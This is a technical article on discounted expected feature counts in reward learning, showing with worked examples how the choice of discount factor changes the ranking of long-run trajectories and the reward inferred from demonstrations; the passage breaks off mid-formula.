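# Discounted expected feature counts, and how the discount factor changes the comparison of long-run trajectories in reward learning

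## Markov decision processes, features and learned rewards

Discounted expected feature counts summarise long-run behaviour in a short list of numbers. They come from reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function (a score for situations and actions) from what people do or from which of two behaviours they prefer. To compute them, a researcher describes each moment by a few measurable features, such as a car's lane or its distance from the next car, and adds up each feature over time, giving later moments less weight. The discount factor γ sets how fast the weight falls. The underlying model of a task comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

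### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions available to the decision-maker (the "agent"), transition probabilities, a start distribution from which the first state is drawn, and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

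Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, include an exercise about a shop that sells widgets and can store up to five. The state is the stock at the start of the day, and the action is to order zero, two or four widgets. Between zero and four customers arrive each day, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each buys a widget if any are left. The reward is the day's profit, which is 1.2 per widget sold minus a rent of 1, a storage cost of 0.05 per widget, and an ordering cost equal to the square root of the number ordered.

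A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Order four when the stock is one or less, otherwise order nothing" is a policy. A trajectory is the record of what then happens. Suppose the shop opens with one widget, orders four, and two customers come: it loses 0.65 that day and has three widgets left. Next day it orders nothing, two customers come again, and it makes 1.25. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, where γ^t multiplies the reward t steps ahead:

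G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For these two days the return is −0.65 + 1.25γ, so the same sales at the same prices give a gain of 0.475 at γ = 0.9 and a loss of 0.025 at γ = 0.5. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over start states, customers and any randomness in the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

### Why discount, and by how much

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 every step counts equally. Researchers give several reasons for choosing a value in between, but these reasons do not all support the same value.

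One reason to discount is to keep total reward finite. A shop that earns 1 a day forever and a shop that earns 2 a day forever both have infinite totals, so the totals cannot be used to rank them. With γ below 1, the first total becomes 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and the second is twice that. More generally, the return is finite if rewards are bounded and γ < 1 (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Any γ below 1 is enough, so the need for a finite total does not determine which value to use. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and describes two other ways to keep the sums finite: an action that ends the task once the agent reaches its goal, or an objective that averages reward per step.

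Discounting can also represent a chance that the process stops. Suppose the landlord closes the shop for good with probability 1 − γ each day. The profit t days ahead then arrives only if the shop has survived t days, which has probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted sum of profits up to closure equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out this identity and note that a constant γ misrepresents a risk of stopping that depends on the state or the action. For example, reckless driving raises the risk that a trip ends early.

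Discounting can also reflect a plain preference for earlier rewards. Economists can read (1 − γ)/γ as an interest rate per step, as Dewanto and Gallagher note. At 5% a year, the shop's daily γ would be about 0.99987. A one-in-a-thousand daily chance of closure gives 0.999 instead, and an owner who faces both should multiply the two factors. The length of a step also matters, because the same γ discounts future rewards far more quickly in real time for a car controller that decides ten times a second than for a shop that decides once a day.

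People probably do not discount rewards by γ^t, under which each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) contrasts this with hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps ahead has weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the step from t = 9 to t = 10 only multiplies it by 10/11. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may choose $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, but wait the extra day for $1.10 when both dates are a year away. No single γ reproduces both choices, so γ is probably only an approximation when the demonstrator is a person.

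The remaining reason concerns the algorithm. Value iteration, a standard way to compute optimal values, starts from a guess and improves it in repeated sweeps over all states. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This bound guarantees that the error falls to a hundredth of its initial size within 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and within 459 at γ = 0.99. Methods that learn from samples also get noisier estimates at higher γ, because a sum over many random steps varies more than a sum over few. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a trade-off in which a higher γ slows convergence and a lower one can yield policies that are suboptimal for the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs, reports that larger discount factors make long-horizon planning easier but learning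 less stable.

In practice, this last reason often determines the choice of γ. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on fast learning from prior data, computes γ from the episode length T as (T/5 − 1)/(T/5), kept between 0.95 and 0.995. Between those limits, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that carry most of the discounted weight, is a fifth of the episode. The formula does not account for anyone's preferences or the risk of stopping. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that γ should ideally come from the task, but that practitioners lower it for stability even when the objective includes no discounting.

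Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor inherent when it encodes a fact about the task, such as time preference or random termination, and artificial when it belongs to the solution method. For the shop, the closure risk alone gives an effective horizon of 1,000 days, and an engineer who picks γ = 0.95 to stabilise training cuts it to 20. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this leads to a worse policy, but the engineer can at least measure the loss against the known reward. When the reward is unknown and must be inferred from someone's behaviour, the mismatch is harder to see. Here, the true discount factor is the one by which the demonstrator or judge weighs the future, and the assumed discount factor is the one in the learning algorithm.

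### Features and the linear reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) motivates its method with driving, where a good reward is harder to write down than profit. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify the weights on these factors. Engineers often tweak a reward by hand instead, until the behaviour looks right.

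The linear reward splits this job in two. The designer lists what might matter, as a feature vector φ(s) of numbers between 0 and 1 that describes state s. How much each item matters goes into a separate list, the reward weights w, and the reward is the weighted sum

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Features can describe state-action pairs in the same way. Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute values of the true weights to sum to at most 1, so that every reward lies between -1 and 1.

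In their driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres a second, faster than all the other traffic, so speed needs no feature. Five features record whether the car is in the left, middle or right lane, or off the road on the left or right. Ten more record the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision. For a driving style that avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, one set of weights from their experiments has 0.0318 for the right lane, −0.0767 for a collision and −0.0035 for being off the road on the right. A step in the right lane with a collision therefore scores 0.0318 − 0.0767 = −0.0449. On these features alone, swerving off the road on the right is better, at −0.0035, and a driver in this simulator sometimes has to do this.

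The weakness of this approach is that the reward can depend only on the features the designer lists. If the designer leaves out pedestrians, no choice of weights can make the reward depend on them. Giving every state-action pair its own feature allows any reward to be expressed, but then there are as many weights to learn as pairs. Working systems fall between these extremes. For example, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a helicopter controller for which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features.

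Because the reward is linear in the features and the weights w are the same at every step, the weights factor out of the discounted sum. This leaves the feature counts μ, the expected discounted total of each feature. The value of a policy is then w · μ, so two policies with the same feature counts have the same value under every choice of weights.

### Learning a reward from behaviour and from comparisons

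Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of finding the reward from behaviour that is optimal in an MDP. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) refers to both this problem and the methods that address it.

Behaviour cloning, the obvious alternative, copies the expert's actions directly. Gammelli and colleagues compare it with reward learning on a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A robot that has learned only to turn right at a particular junction has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, while one that has learned to value high speed limits and few stop signs can still plan a route. Arora and Doshi note that a small change in the environment, such as in how noisy its transitions are, can make a learned policy useless while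 the reward stays valid.

IRL is difficult because behaviour underdetermines the reward. Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy outperforms suboptimal ones by as much as possible.

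Four years later, Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the problem. They assumed a linear reward with known features and an expert who tries, though not necessarily successfully, to maximise it. They looked for a policy whose feature counts come close to the expert's. Such a policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. Much later work built on this idea. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) traces its development through maximum-entropy IRL, which picks the most random distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature counts, to methods that replace the linear reward with a neural network.

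An algorithm can learn a reward from people's preferences as well as from demonstrations. A person watches two short pieces of a trajectory, called segments, and says which is better. To fit a reward to many such answers, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people judge. In the partial-return model, people tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares this model with one based on regret, which is roughly how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour, and gives discounted versions of both. It uses separate symbols for the ground-truth discount factor and the one used during learning, which a designer may infer from data or set by hand.

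Whether a reward is learned from demonstrations or comparisons, each long trajectory is reduced to one discounted sum per feature. Take two drives of two minutes each, at ten steps a second. The first is smooth for a minute and then full of near misses, and the second is the other way round. At γ = 0.99 the second minute carries about 0.24% of the total weight, and at γ = 0.999 it carries about 35%. If a person prefers one of these drives, an algorithm that assumes 0.99 will attribute the preference almost entirely to the first minute, regardless of the person's actual reason. The choice of γ can therefore affect both which of two long trajectories ranks higher and what reward a learner infers from somebody's choice between them.

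## How discounting turns a trajectory into a weighted sum of features

The feature counts of a single trajectory are the feature vectors of its states, added up with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on:

μ(trajectory) = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The result is a list with one number per feature. The feature counts of a policy π are the average of this sum over the trajectories it produces:

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

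Here Σ sums over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and E is the expected value. Abbeel and Ng call this vector the "feature expectations", as do many later papers.

### From rewards to feature counts

The derivation that connects feature counts to the value of a policy is short:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)]

= E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)]

= w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]

= w · μ(π)

The top line defines value, and the next line substitutes the linear reward w · φ for R. Since w is constant, it can then move outside the sum and the expected value, which leaves the definition of μ(π) inside the brackets.

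The derivation fails if the weights change over time, for example because a demonstrator cares more about comfort towards the end of a long drive. It also requires the same γ for all features. A person who discounts future effort more steeply than future output would need a separate γ for each. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the same derivation for features of state-action pairs and for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps T. There, γ may equal 1, since a sum of T bounded terms is finite.

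### Size, normalisation and the chance of stopping

Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so a feature count is largest when the feature equals 1 at every step. This maximum is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying S by γ removes the leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) state this bound on each entry of the feature counts in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*.

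A raw count is hard to interpret without knowing γ. A count of 9 is close to the maximum of 10 at γ = 0.9, but less than one per cent of the maximum of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Multiplying by (1 − γ) removes this difference in scale. The time weights become (1 − γ)γ^t, which sum to one, so each normalised feature count is a weighted average of the feature over time and lies between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng rescaled counts this way when they plotted how quickly their algorithms approached an expert's counts on a 128-by-128 grid. At a fixed γ, normalising multiplies the value of every policy by the same positive number, so it does not change their ranking.

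The weights (1 − γ)γ^t are also probabilities. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, the expected number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), and the raw feature counts are the expected undiscounted totals up to the stop. Step t is the last one with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so the normalised feature counts are the expected feature vector at the last step. They can therefore be estimated by running the policy many times with this random stopping and averaging the feature vectors from the last step of each run.

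### Steady output against investment

A small example with two features, output and effort, shows how the counts behave. Trajectory A yields output 0.5 at every step and requires no effort. Trajectory B requires effort 1 and yields no output at steps 0 to 4, then yields output 1 with no effort at every step from 5 onwards. B could describe a workshop that spends five days building a machine and then uses it.

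For A, the output count is half the maximum, 0.5/(1 − γ), and the effort count is 0. For B, the effort count is the sum of the first five weights:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

The trajectory's output count is the sum of the later weights, γ⁵ + γ⁶ + …. Factoring out γ⁵ leaves 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), so the output count is γ⁵/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, γ⁵ is 0.59049, so the output count is about 5.90 and the effort count is about 4.10.

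| γ | A (output, effort) | B (output, effort) | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (2.5, 0) | (1.64, 3.36) | (0.5, 0) | (0.328, 0.672) |
| 0.9 | (5, 0) | (5.90, 4.10) | (0.5, 0) | (0.590, 0.410) |
| 0.99 | (50, 0) | (95.10, 4.90) | (0.5, 0) | (0.951, 0.049) |

A's normalised counts are the same in every row because its features are constant, and a weighted average of a constant is that constant. B's counts shift from mostly effort to almost entirely output as γ increases. Exactly one of the two features equals 1 at each step of B, so its normalised counts add up to one, and γ⁵ alone determines the split. Under the stopping interpretation, γ⁵ is the probability that the process continues past the effort phase.

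The trajectories are identical in all three rows, and only the weighting differs. On output alone, this difference is enough to change their order, with A ahead at γ = 0.8 and B ahead at γ = 0.9.

### The effective horizon

The discount weights after the first H steps sum to γ^H/(1 − γ). The weights over all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the first H steps carry a fraction 1 − γ^H of the total. The first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight at γ = 0.99, but only about 10% at γ = 0.999.

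When γ is close to 1, the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps covers about 63% of the weight, because γ^(1/(1 − γ)) is close to 1/e, or 0.37. More than a third of the weight falls on later steps, so the effective horizon is a rough scale rather than a cutoff. In the example, the effective horizon at γ = 0.8 is five steps, the length of B's effort phase, and the remaining 33% of the weight falls on the output.

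Anyone who computes feature counts from trajectories of finite length needs a more careful answer, because the computation has to end somewhere. There are two common formulas, and they measure the error differently. Abbeel and Ng limit the absolute error in each count. The omitted tail is at most γ^H/(1 − γ), and requiring this to be no more than ε gives

H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)).

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) instead limits the share of the total discount weight that is omitted by stopping after H steps. This share is γ^H, so the smallest H that keeps it at or below ε is log_γ(ε), rounded up to a whole step. The error in the normalised counts has the same limit, ε.

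| γ | Steps for an absolute error of 0.01 | Steps for a relative error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 4,603 |

The gap widens as γ increases because the absolute criterion becomes stricter. At γ = 0.999, an error of 0.01 is one part in 100,000 of the largest possible count. The relative criterion is usually enough for comparing policies at one γ. The absolute criterion makes sense when a guarantee is stated in units of raw value, like Abbeel and Ng's.

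"Relative" here means relative to the largest possible count, and the error can be a much larger share of a particular feature's own count. Cutting trajectory B after ten steps at γ = 0.9 omits 35% of the weight. The effort count stays at 4.10 because all the effort comes early, but the output count falls from 5.90 to 2.42, a loss of 59%. Recorded demonstrations that end early can distort the counts in the same way, and the distortion is worst for features that appear late.

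The effective horizon stays constant over time only when the weights have the form γ^t. Leike also gives the horizon for other discount functions. For example, if the reward at time t has weight 1/t², an agent at time t must look roughly (1/ε − 1)t steps ahead to cover all but a share ε of the remaining weight. To cover 99% of it, an agent at t = 10 would have to look about 990 steps ahead, and an agent at t = 100 about 9,900.

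### One-hot features and the occupancy measure

Suppose a designer creates one feature for every state-action pair, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and takes that action, and 0 otherwise. Features of this kind are called "one-hot", because exactly one of them equals 1 at any step. The feature count for the pair (s, a) is then

x(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted expected number of visits to that pair. These numbers form the occupancy measure, and they add up to 1/(1 − γ) because the agent is always in exactly one pair.

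The feature counts for any other choice of features follow from the occupancy measure. Each visit to (s, a) contributes φ(s, a), so

μ(π) = Σ x(s, a) φ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The occupancy measure is therefore the most detailed set of counts available for features of single steps, and an ordinary feature vector compresses it. In trajectory B at γ = 0.9, the occupancies of the five effort steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, and that of the productive state is 5.9049. The effort feature merges the five separate numbers into their total of 4.0951.

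Occupancy measures also show what happens when policies are mixed. Abbeel and Ng toss a weighted coin at the start of a trajectory and follow the policy it selects throughout. By linearity of expected value, the feature counts mix in the same proportions. With a fair coin between A and B at γ = 0.9, the counts are (5.45, 2.05), halfway between the two. The counts that mixtures can reach form a polytope, a solid shape whose corners are counts of deterministic policies. Problems of realistic size have too many deterministic policies to list. A 128-by-128 grid with four actions in each cell has 4^16,384 of them, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

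Zahavy and colleagues cite a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that an ordinary stochastic policy, which randomises at every step rather than once at the start, can have the same counts as a mixed policy of this kind. In each state, this stochastic policy picks actions in proportion to their occupancies under the mixture.

In the example, suppose A and B are two policies in one MDP. In the start state, the agent can stay, which yields output 0.5 and leaves the state unchanged, or invest, which begins the five steps of effort. A always stays, and B invests at once. At γ = 0.9, "stay" has occupancy 10 under A, and "invest" has occupancy 1 under B. A fair mixture of A and B halves these to 5 and 0.5. The equivalent stochastic policy therefore invests with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, at each step it spends in the start state.

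An agent that tosses a coin at the start, and then invests immediately or never, has feature counts of (5.45, 2.05) at γ = 0.9. An agent that invests with probability 1/11 at each step has the same counts, although it is practically certain to invest eventually, after staying for ten steps on average. Their expected discounted returns at γ = 0.9 are therefore equal, whatever the weights on output and effort. At γ = 0.99 their counts are (72.5, 2.45) and (91.0, 4.46) respectively, so two policies whose feature counts match at one discount factor may have very different counts at another.

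### The recursion and its matrix solution

So far the counts have come from adding up whole trajectories. They also satisfy a recursion, which is how most algorithms compute them. Write μ(s) for the feature counts of a fixed policy that starts in state s. The features of s itself enter with weight 1, and every later term contains at least one factor of γ, so

μ(s) = φ(s) + γE[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …].

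The part in brackets is the same kind of sum, started one step later. By the Markov property its expected value depends only on the state s' that comes next, so it equals μ(s') on average:

μ(s) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s')]

Averaging μ(s) over the start distribution gives μ(π).

We can use the recursion to calculate trajectory B's counts by working backwards from the productive state. There, output is 1 at every step forever, so the counts at γ = 0.9 are (10, 0). One step earlier, the agent exerts effort 1 and discounting multiplies the later counts by 0.9, which gives (9, 1). Continuing backwards gives (8.1, 1.9), (7.29, 2.71), (6.561, 3.439) and, at the start, (5.9049, 4.0951), the counts in the table above.

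For a problem with n states, the recursion is a set of n linear equations per feature. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row for the current state and one column for the next. Let F be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and U the matrix whose rows are the unknown counts. The recursion becomes U = F + γPU, and solving for U gives

U = (I − γP)⁻¹ F,

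where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists for γ below 1, and it equals I + γP + γ²P² + …. Since the powers of P contain the probabilities of being in each state after one step, two steps and so on, the entry of the inverse in row s and column s' is the discounted expected number of visits to s' from s.

This formula also shows why errors in the transition model matter more as γ approaches 1. A wrong entry in P enters the sum at every future step, and when γ is close to 1, many of those steps still have non-negligible weight.

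### Learning feature counts from experience

Solving the equations directly requires a known P and a manageable number of states. The alternative is to learn the counts from experience with temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts each estimate towards the observed outcome of one step plus the current estimate for the next state. The update for feature counts is

μ(s) ← μ(s) + α[φ(s) + γμ(s') − μ(s)],

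where α is a small step size. Suppose the estimate for the last effort state in B is still (0, 0), the estimate for the productive state is already (10, 0), and α = 0.1. The target is (9, 1), and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to (0.9, 0.1).

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) used this method to learn the matrix of discounted future visits, which he called the successor representation, and illustrated it on a navigation task. He proposed that a useful description of a state should reflect which states tend to follow it. Two places on either side of a wall may be close on a map, but their successors differ, so their predicted rewards should differ too.

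Barreto, Dabney and colleagues extended the idea from visits to arbitrary features in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their successor features ψ(s, a) are the feature counts of a policy that starts in state s with action a. Features replace rewards in the recursion, so in principle any reinforcement learning method that estimates values can also estimate successor features. With one-hot features, ψ contains the discounted number of times each transition occurs, which is a slightly finer form of Dayan's representation.

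Successor features were designed for transfer between tasks. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that produces several goods on a stable production line while their prices, the weights w, fluctuate. Once the agent has learned ψ for a policy, it can evaluate that policy at new prices by computing w · ψ, with no further experience. If it has learned successor features for several policies, it can choose in each state the action with the highest value under any of them. With exact estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the old ones. If the estimated values have errors of up to ε, its value can fall short of the best old policy's by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2, while values can reach 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

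The weights need not be known in advance either. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes fitting them by least squares, choosing the w that brings φ · w closest to a sample of observed rewards. The paper discusses successor features as part of zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent trains without knowing its eventual task and must then perform well on a new reward without further training. A dot product is enough to evaluate a known policy on the new reward. Finding the best policy is harder, and searching through all the learned policies takes longer as their number grows. The paper treats methods that avoid this search as zero-shot in the strictest sense.

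Researchers usually obtain the features from a separate learning step, such as training a network to compress its observations, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). That paper and *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describe forward-backward representations, which approximate the discounted future visits directly and so need no explicit list of features. For reward learning, the drawback is that weights on learned features are harder to inspect than weights on output and effort.

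Successor features also depend on the transition probabilities, so a policy's counts change if, say, the road becomes slippery. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights to describe the dynamics, alongside those for the reward. On grid tasks with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, against 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method. A version trained with varied dynamics but a fixed reward reached 91.3%, so most of the gain probably came from exposure to different dynamics. The evidence comes from a single grid benchmark. When the method reuses counts under new dynamics, it follows those dynamics exactly only for the first transition, and its error bound includes a term for the mismatch between the old and new dynamics.

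Successor features ψ already contain the weights γ^t, so Barreto and colleagues and Di Ventura and colleagues both hold γ fixed across their families of tasks. An agent can keep its successor features when the reward weights w change, but it has to recompute them when γ changes. Similarly, a researcher who has stored only the discounted counts of a set of demonstrations at γ = 0.9 needs the full trajectories to compute the counts at γ = 0.99.

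### Information that the sum leaves out

Discounted feature counts reflect when a feature occurs only through the weight on each time step. At γ = 0.9, a trajectory with output 0.590 and effort 0.410 at every step has the same counts as B. A linear reward on these two features therefore assigns both trajectories the same value, although many people would distinguish five hard days followed by permanent ease from moderate effort without end. At γ = 0.99, the constant trajectory has counts of (59.0, 41.0) and B has (95.10, 4.90), so changing the discount factor separates this pair, but it also makes other pairs coincide.

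Changing γ cannot make expected feature counts reflect variance. Suppose a fair coin flip at the start decides whether output will be 1 forever or 0 forever. The expected output at every step is 0.5, so this gamble has the same feature counts as A at every discount factor. A cautious person would choose A, but taking the expected value removes the difference between A and the gamble before the discount weights are applied.

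Unless the state records the relevant history, the sum also cannot represent preferences about a trajectory as a whole, such as whether a drive contained at least one collision or how long the longest unbroken stretch of effort lasted. With a feature that marks every collision, three collisions count as roughly three times as bad as one. To mark only the first, the designer has to add a record of whether a collision has already happened to the state. The first-collision feature then equals 1 at most once, and its count is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the time of the first collision and the term is zero if none occurs. This restores additivity but makes the state space larger. Gleave and Toyer note that the original formulation of maximum causal entropy IRL, a variant of maximum-entropy IRL, allowed features of entire trajectories. Their primer uses only features that decompose into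 single steps, which makes the derivations much shorter.

### Changing the length of a step

Because γ applies once per step, it must change when the step length changes. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) show in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that if γ applies to one unit of time and the new step lasts δt units, the discount factor per step should be γ^δt and the reward per step should be multiplied by δt. Under the stopping interpretation, the exponent is needed because the chance of surviving a whole step must equal the chance of surviving all its parts in succession.

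A controller that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds. If the rate rises to 50 actions a second and γ stays the same, the horizon is still 100 steps but lasts only two seconds. To keep the horizon at ten seconds, γ has to rise to 0.99^(1/5), about 0.998.

The same mistake changes feature counts. If each step in the running example becomes two half-steps, B's effort phase lasts ten half-steps. With the corrected factor of √0.9, about 0.949, B's normalised counts remain (0.590, 0.410). With γ left at 0.9, they become (0.349, 0.651), and B's output count drops below A's even though neither trajectory has changed. The raw counts fall by 2.6% even with the corrected factor, because discounting now begins halfway through a step that was previously undiscounted.

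Short steps cause a problem even after γ is corrected. Tallec and colleagues prove that the gap between the values of different actions in the same state shrinks in proportion to the step length δt. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second has little effect on a ten-second total, so even a modest estimation error can reverse the ranking of two actions. In their experiments, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms collapsed at small time steps for this reason. Successor features obey the same recursion as values, so ψ(s, a) also becomes nearly identical for different actions when the steps are very short.

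## When the discount factor reverses which trajectory or policy ranks higher

On output alone, trajectory A ranks above trajectory B at γ = 0.8 and below it at γ = 0.9. A's normalised output is 0.5 and B's is γ⁵, so they tie when γ⁵ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.871. B ranks higher at every larger discount factor.

### How the cost of effort moves the threshold

If output has weight 1 and effort has weight −0.5, B's normalised value is γ⁵ − 0.5(1 − γ⁵). This equals A's value of 0.5 when γ⁵ = 2/3, or γ ≈ 0.922. At γ = 0.9, B still leads on output, but A leads overall, by 5 to 3.86 in unnormalised value. If effort has weight −c, A and B tie when γ⁵ = (0.5 + c)/(1 + c).

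| Cost of effort, c | γ at the tie | Effective horizon at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.871 | 8 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.922 | 13 steps |
| 1 | 0.944 | 18 steps |
| 10 | 0.991 | 108 steps |
| 100 | 0.999 | 1,008 steps |

Each extra unit of c adds about ten steps to the effective horizon at the threshold. It lowers B's total reward by 5 over the five effort steps, and B then gains 0.5 per step on A, so B needs ten more steps to catch up. The threshold discount factor stays below 1 for any finite c, because the effort ends and the gain continues forever.

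In finance, the interest rate at such a tie is called the internal rate of return, the rate at which an investment breaks even. With γ = 1/(1 + ρ), switching from A to B has an internal rate of return ρ of 14.9% per step if effort has zero weight, and 8.4% if its weight is −0.5. B ranks higher than A at any lower interest rate.

As γ increases, B can overtake A only once. The difference B − A is negative for five steps and positive from then on. Dividing its discounted sum by γ⁵ does not change the sign, and the early terms become −0.5/γ⁵ up to −0.5/γ. These move towards zero as γ grows, while later terms such as 0.5γ and 0.5γ² increase, so the whole expression rises and crosses zero at most once. The same argument works for any pair of trajectories in which one is behind at first and ahead at every later step.

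### Rankings that reverse more than once

Other pairs can change places repeatedly. Suppose a single feature with positive weight takes the values 1/6, 0 and 1 on trajectory X and 0, 5/6 and 0 on trajectory Y, and is zero on both from then on. The difference between their feature counts is

μ(X) − μ(Y) = 1/6 − (5/6)γ + γ² = (γ − 1/3)(γ − 1/2).

The trajectories tie at γ = 1/3 and γ = 1/2. Y ranks higher between these values, and X ranks higher on both sides.

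| γ | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.207 | 0.167 | X |
| 1/3 | 0.278 | 0.278 | tie |
| 0.4 | 0.327 | 0.333 | Y |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.417 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.977 | 0.750 | X |

X ranks higher at low γ because of its larger initial value, and at high γ because of its large value at step 2. At intermediate γ, X's initial advantage is too small and its last value too heavily discounted to outweigh Y's middle value, so Y ranks higher, but never by more than 1/144.

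Double reversals can also occur at discount factors researchers normally use. If the three values are 100 steps apart instead of one, the ties move to γ ≈ 0.989 and γ ≈ 0.993. X then ranks higher at 0.98, Y at 0.99, and X again at 0.999. Someone who tried only 0.98 and 0.999 would conclude that the ranking does not depend on γ.

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the ranking can reverse as γ changes. For two trajectories of finite length, the number of positive values of γ at which they tie is at most the number of sign changes in their step-by-step differences, ignoring zeros. If repeated roots are counted separately, the number of ties equals this bound or is smaller by an even number. Some ties may occur above γ = 1, where they do not matter. The differences between X and Y have signs +, −, +, so there are two ties or none. If Y's middle value were 1/2 instead of 5/6, there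 would be none, and X would rank higher at every γ.

The same arithmetic causes a well-known problem in finance. Multiplied by six, Y − X describes a project that costs 1 now, pays 5 next year and costs 6 the year after, like a mine that needs an expensive clean-up. Its internal rates of return are 100% and 200%. A common rule is to accept a project if its internal rate of return exceeds the cost of borrowing. At a borrowing cost of 50%, both rates exceed it, but the project's present value is −1/3.

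A simple check can sometimes rule out reversals altogether. Let d_t be the difference at step t and D_t the running total of the differences up to that step. For γ < 1,

Σ γ^t d_t = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D_t.

If one trajectory's running total never falls below the other's, the right-hand side cannot be negative, and that trajectory ranks at least as high at every discount factor. A and B do not meet this condition, because B's running total is lower than A's for the first nine steps.

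There is no general limit on the number of reversals, even between two policies. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) construct a problem in which the first choice gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the second leads through a chain of states with different rewards. The value of the chain is a polynomial in γ, and they choose the chain's rewards so that this polynomial equals 1 at any given list of discount factors. With six states, the ranking can reverse at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, using rewards along the chain of about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. Between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the two values never differ by more than half a per cent, so the wrong choice there would lose little value.

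### From trajectories to policies

A stationary policy follows the same rule each time the agent is in a given state. Its feature counts are (I − γP)⁻¹F, as in the matrix solution above. By Cramer's rule, each entry of the inverse is a ratio of two determinants, both polynomials in γ. The policy's value, w · μ, is therefore also a ratio of polynomials in γ.

The policy that invests with probability 1/11 at each step in the start state is an example. On output alone, its value is

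(5(1 − γ) + γ⁵) / ((1 − γ)(11 − 10γ)),

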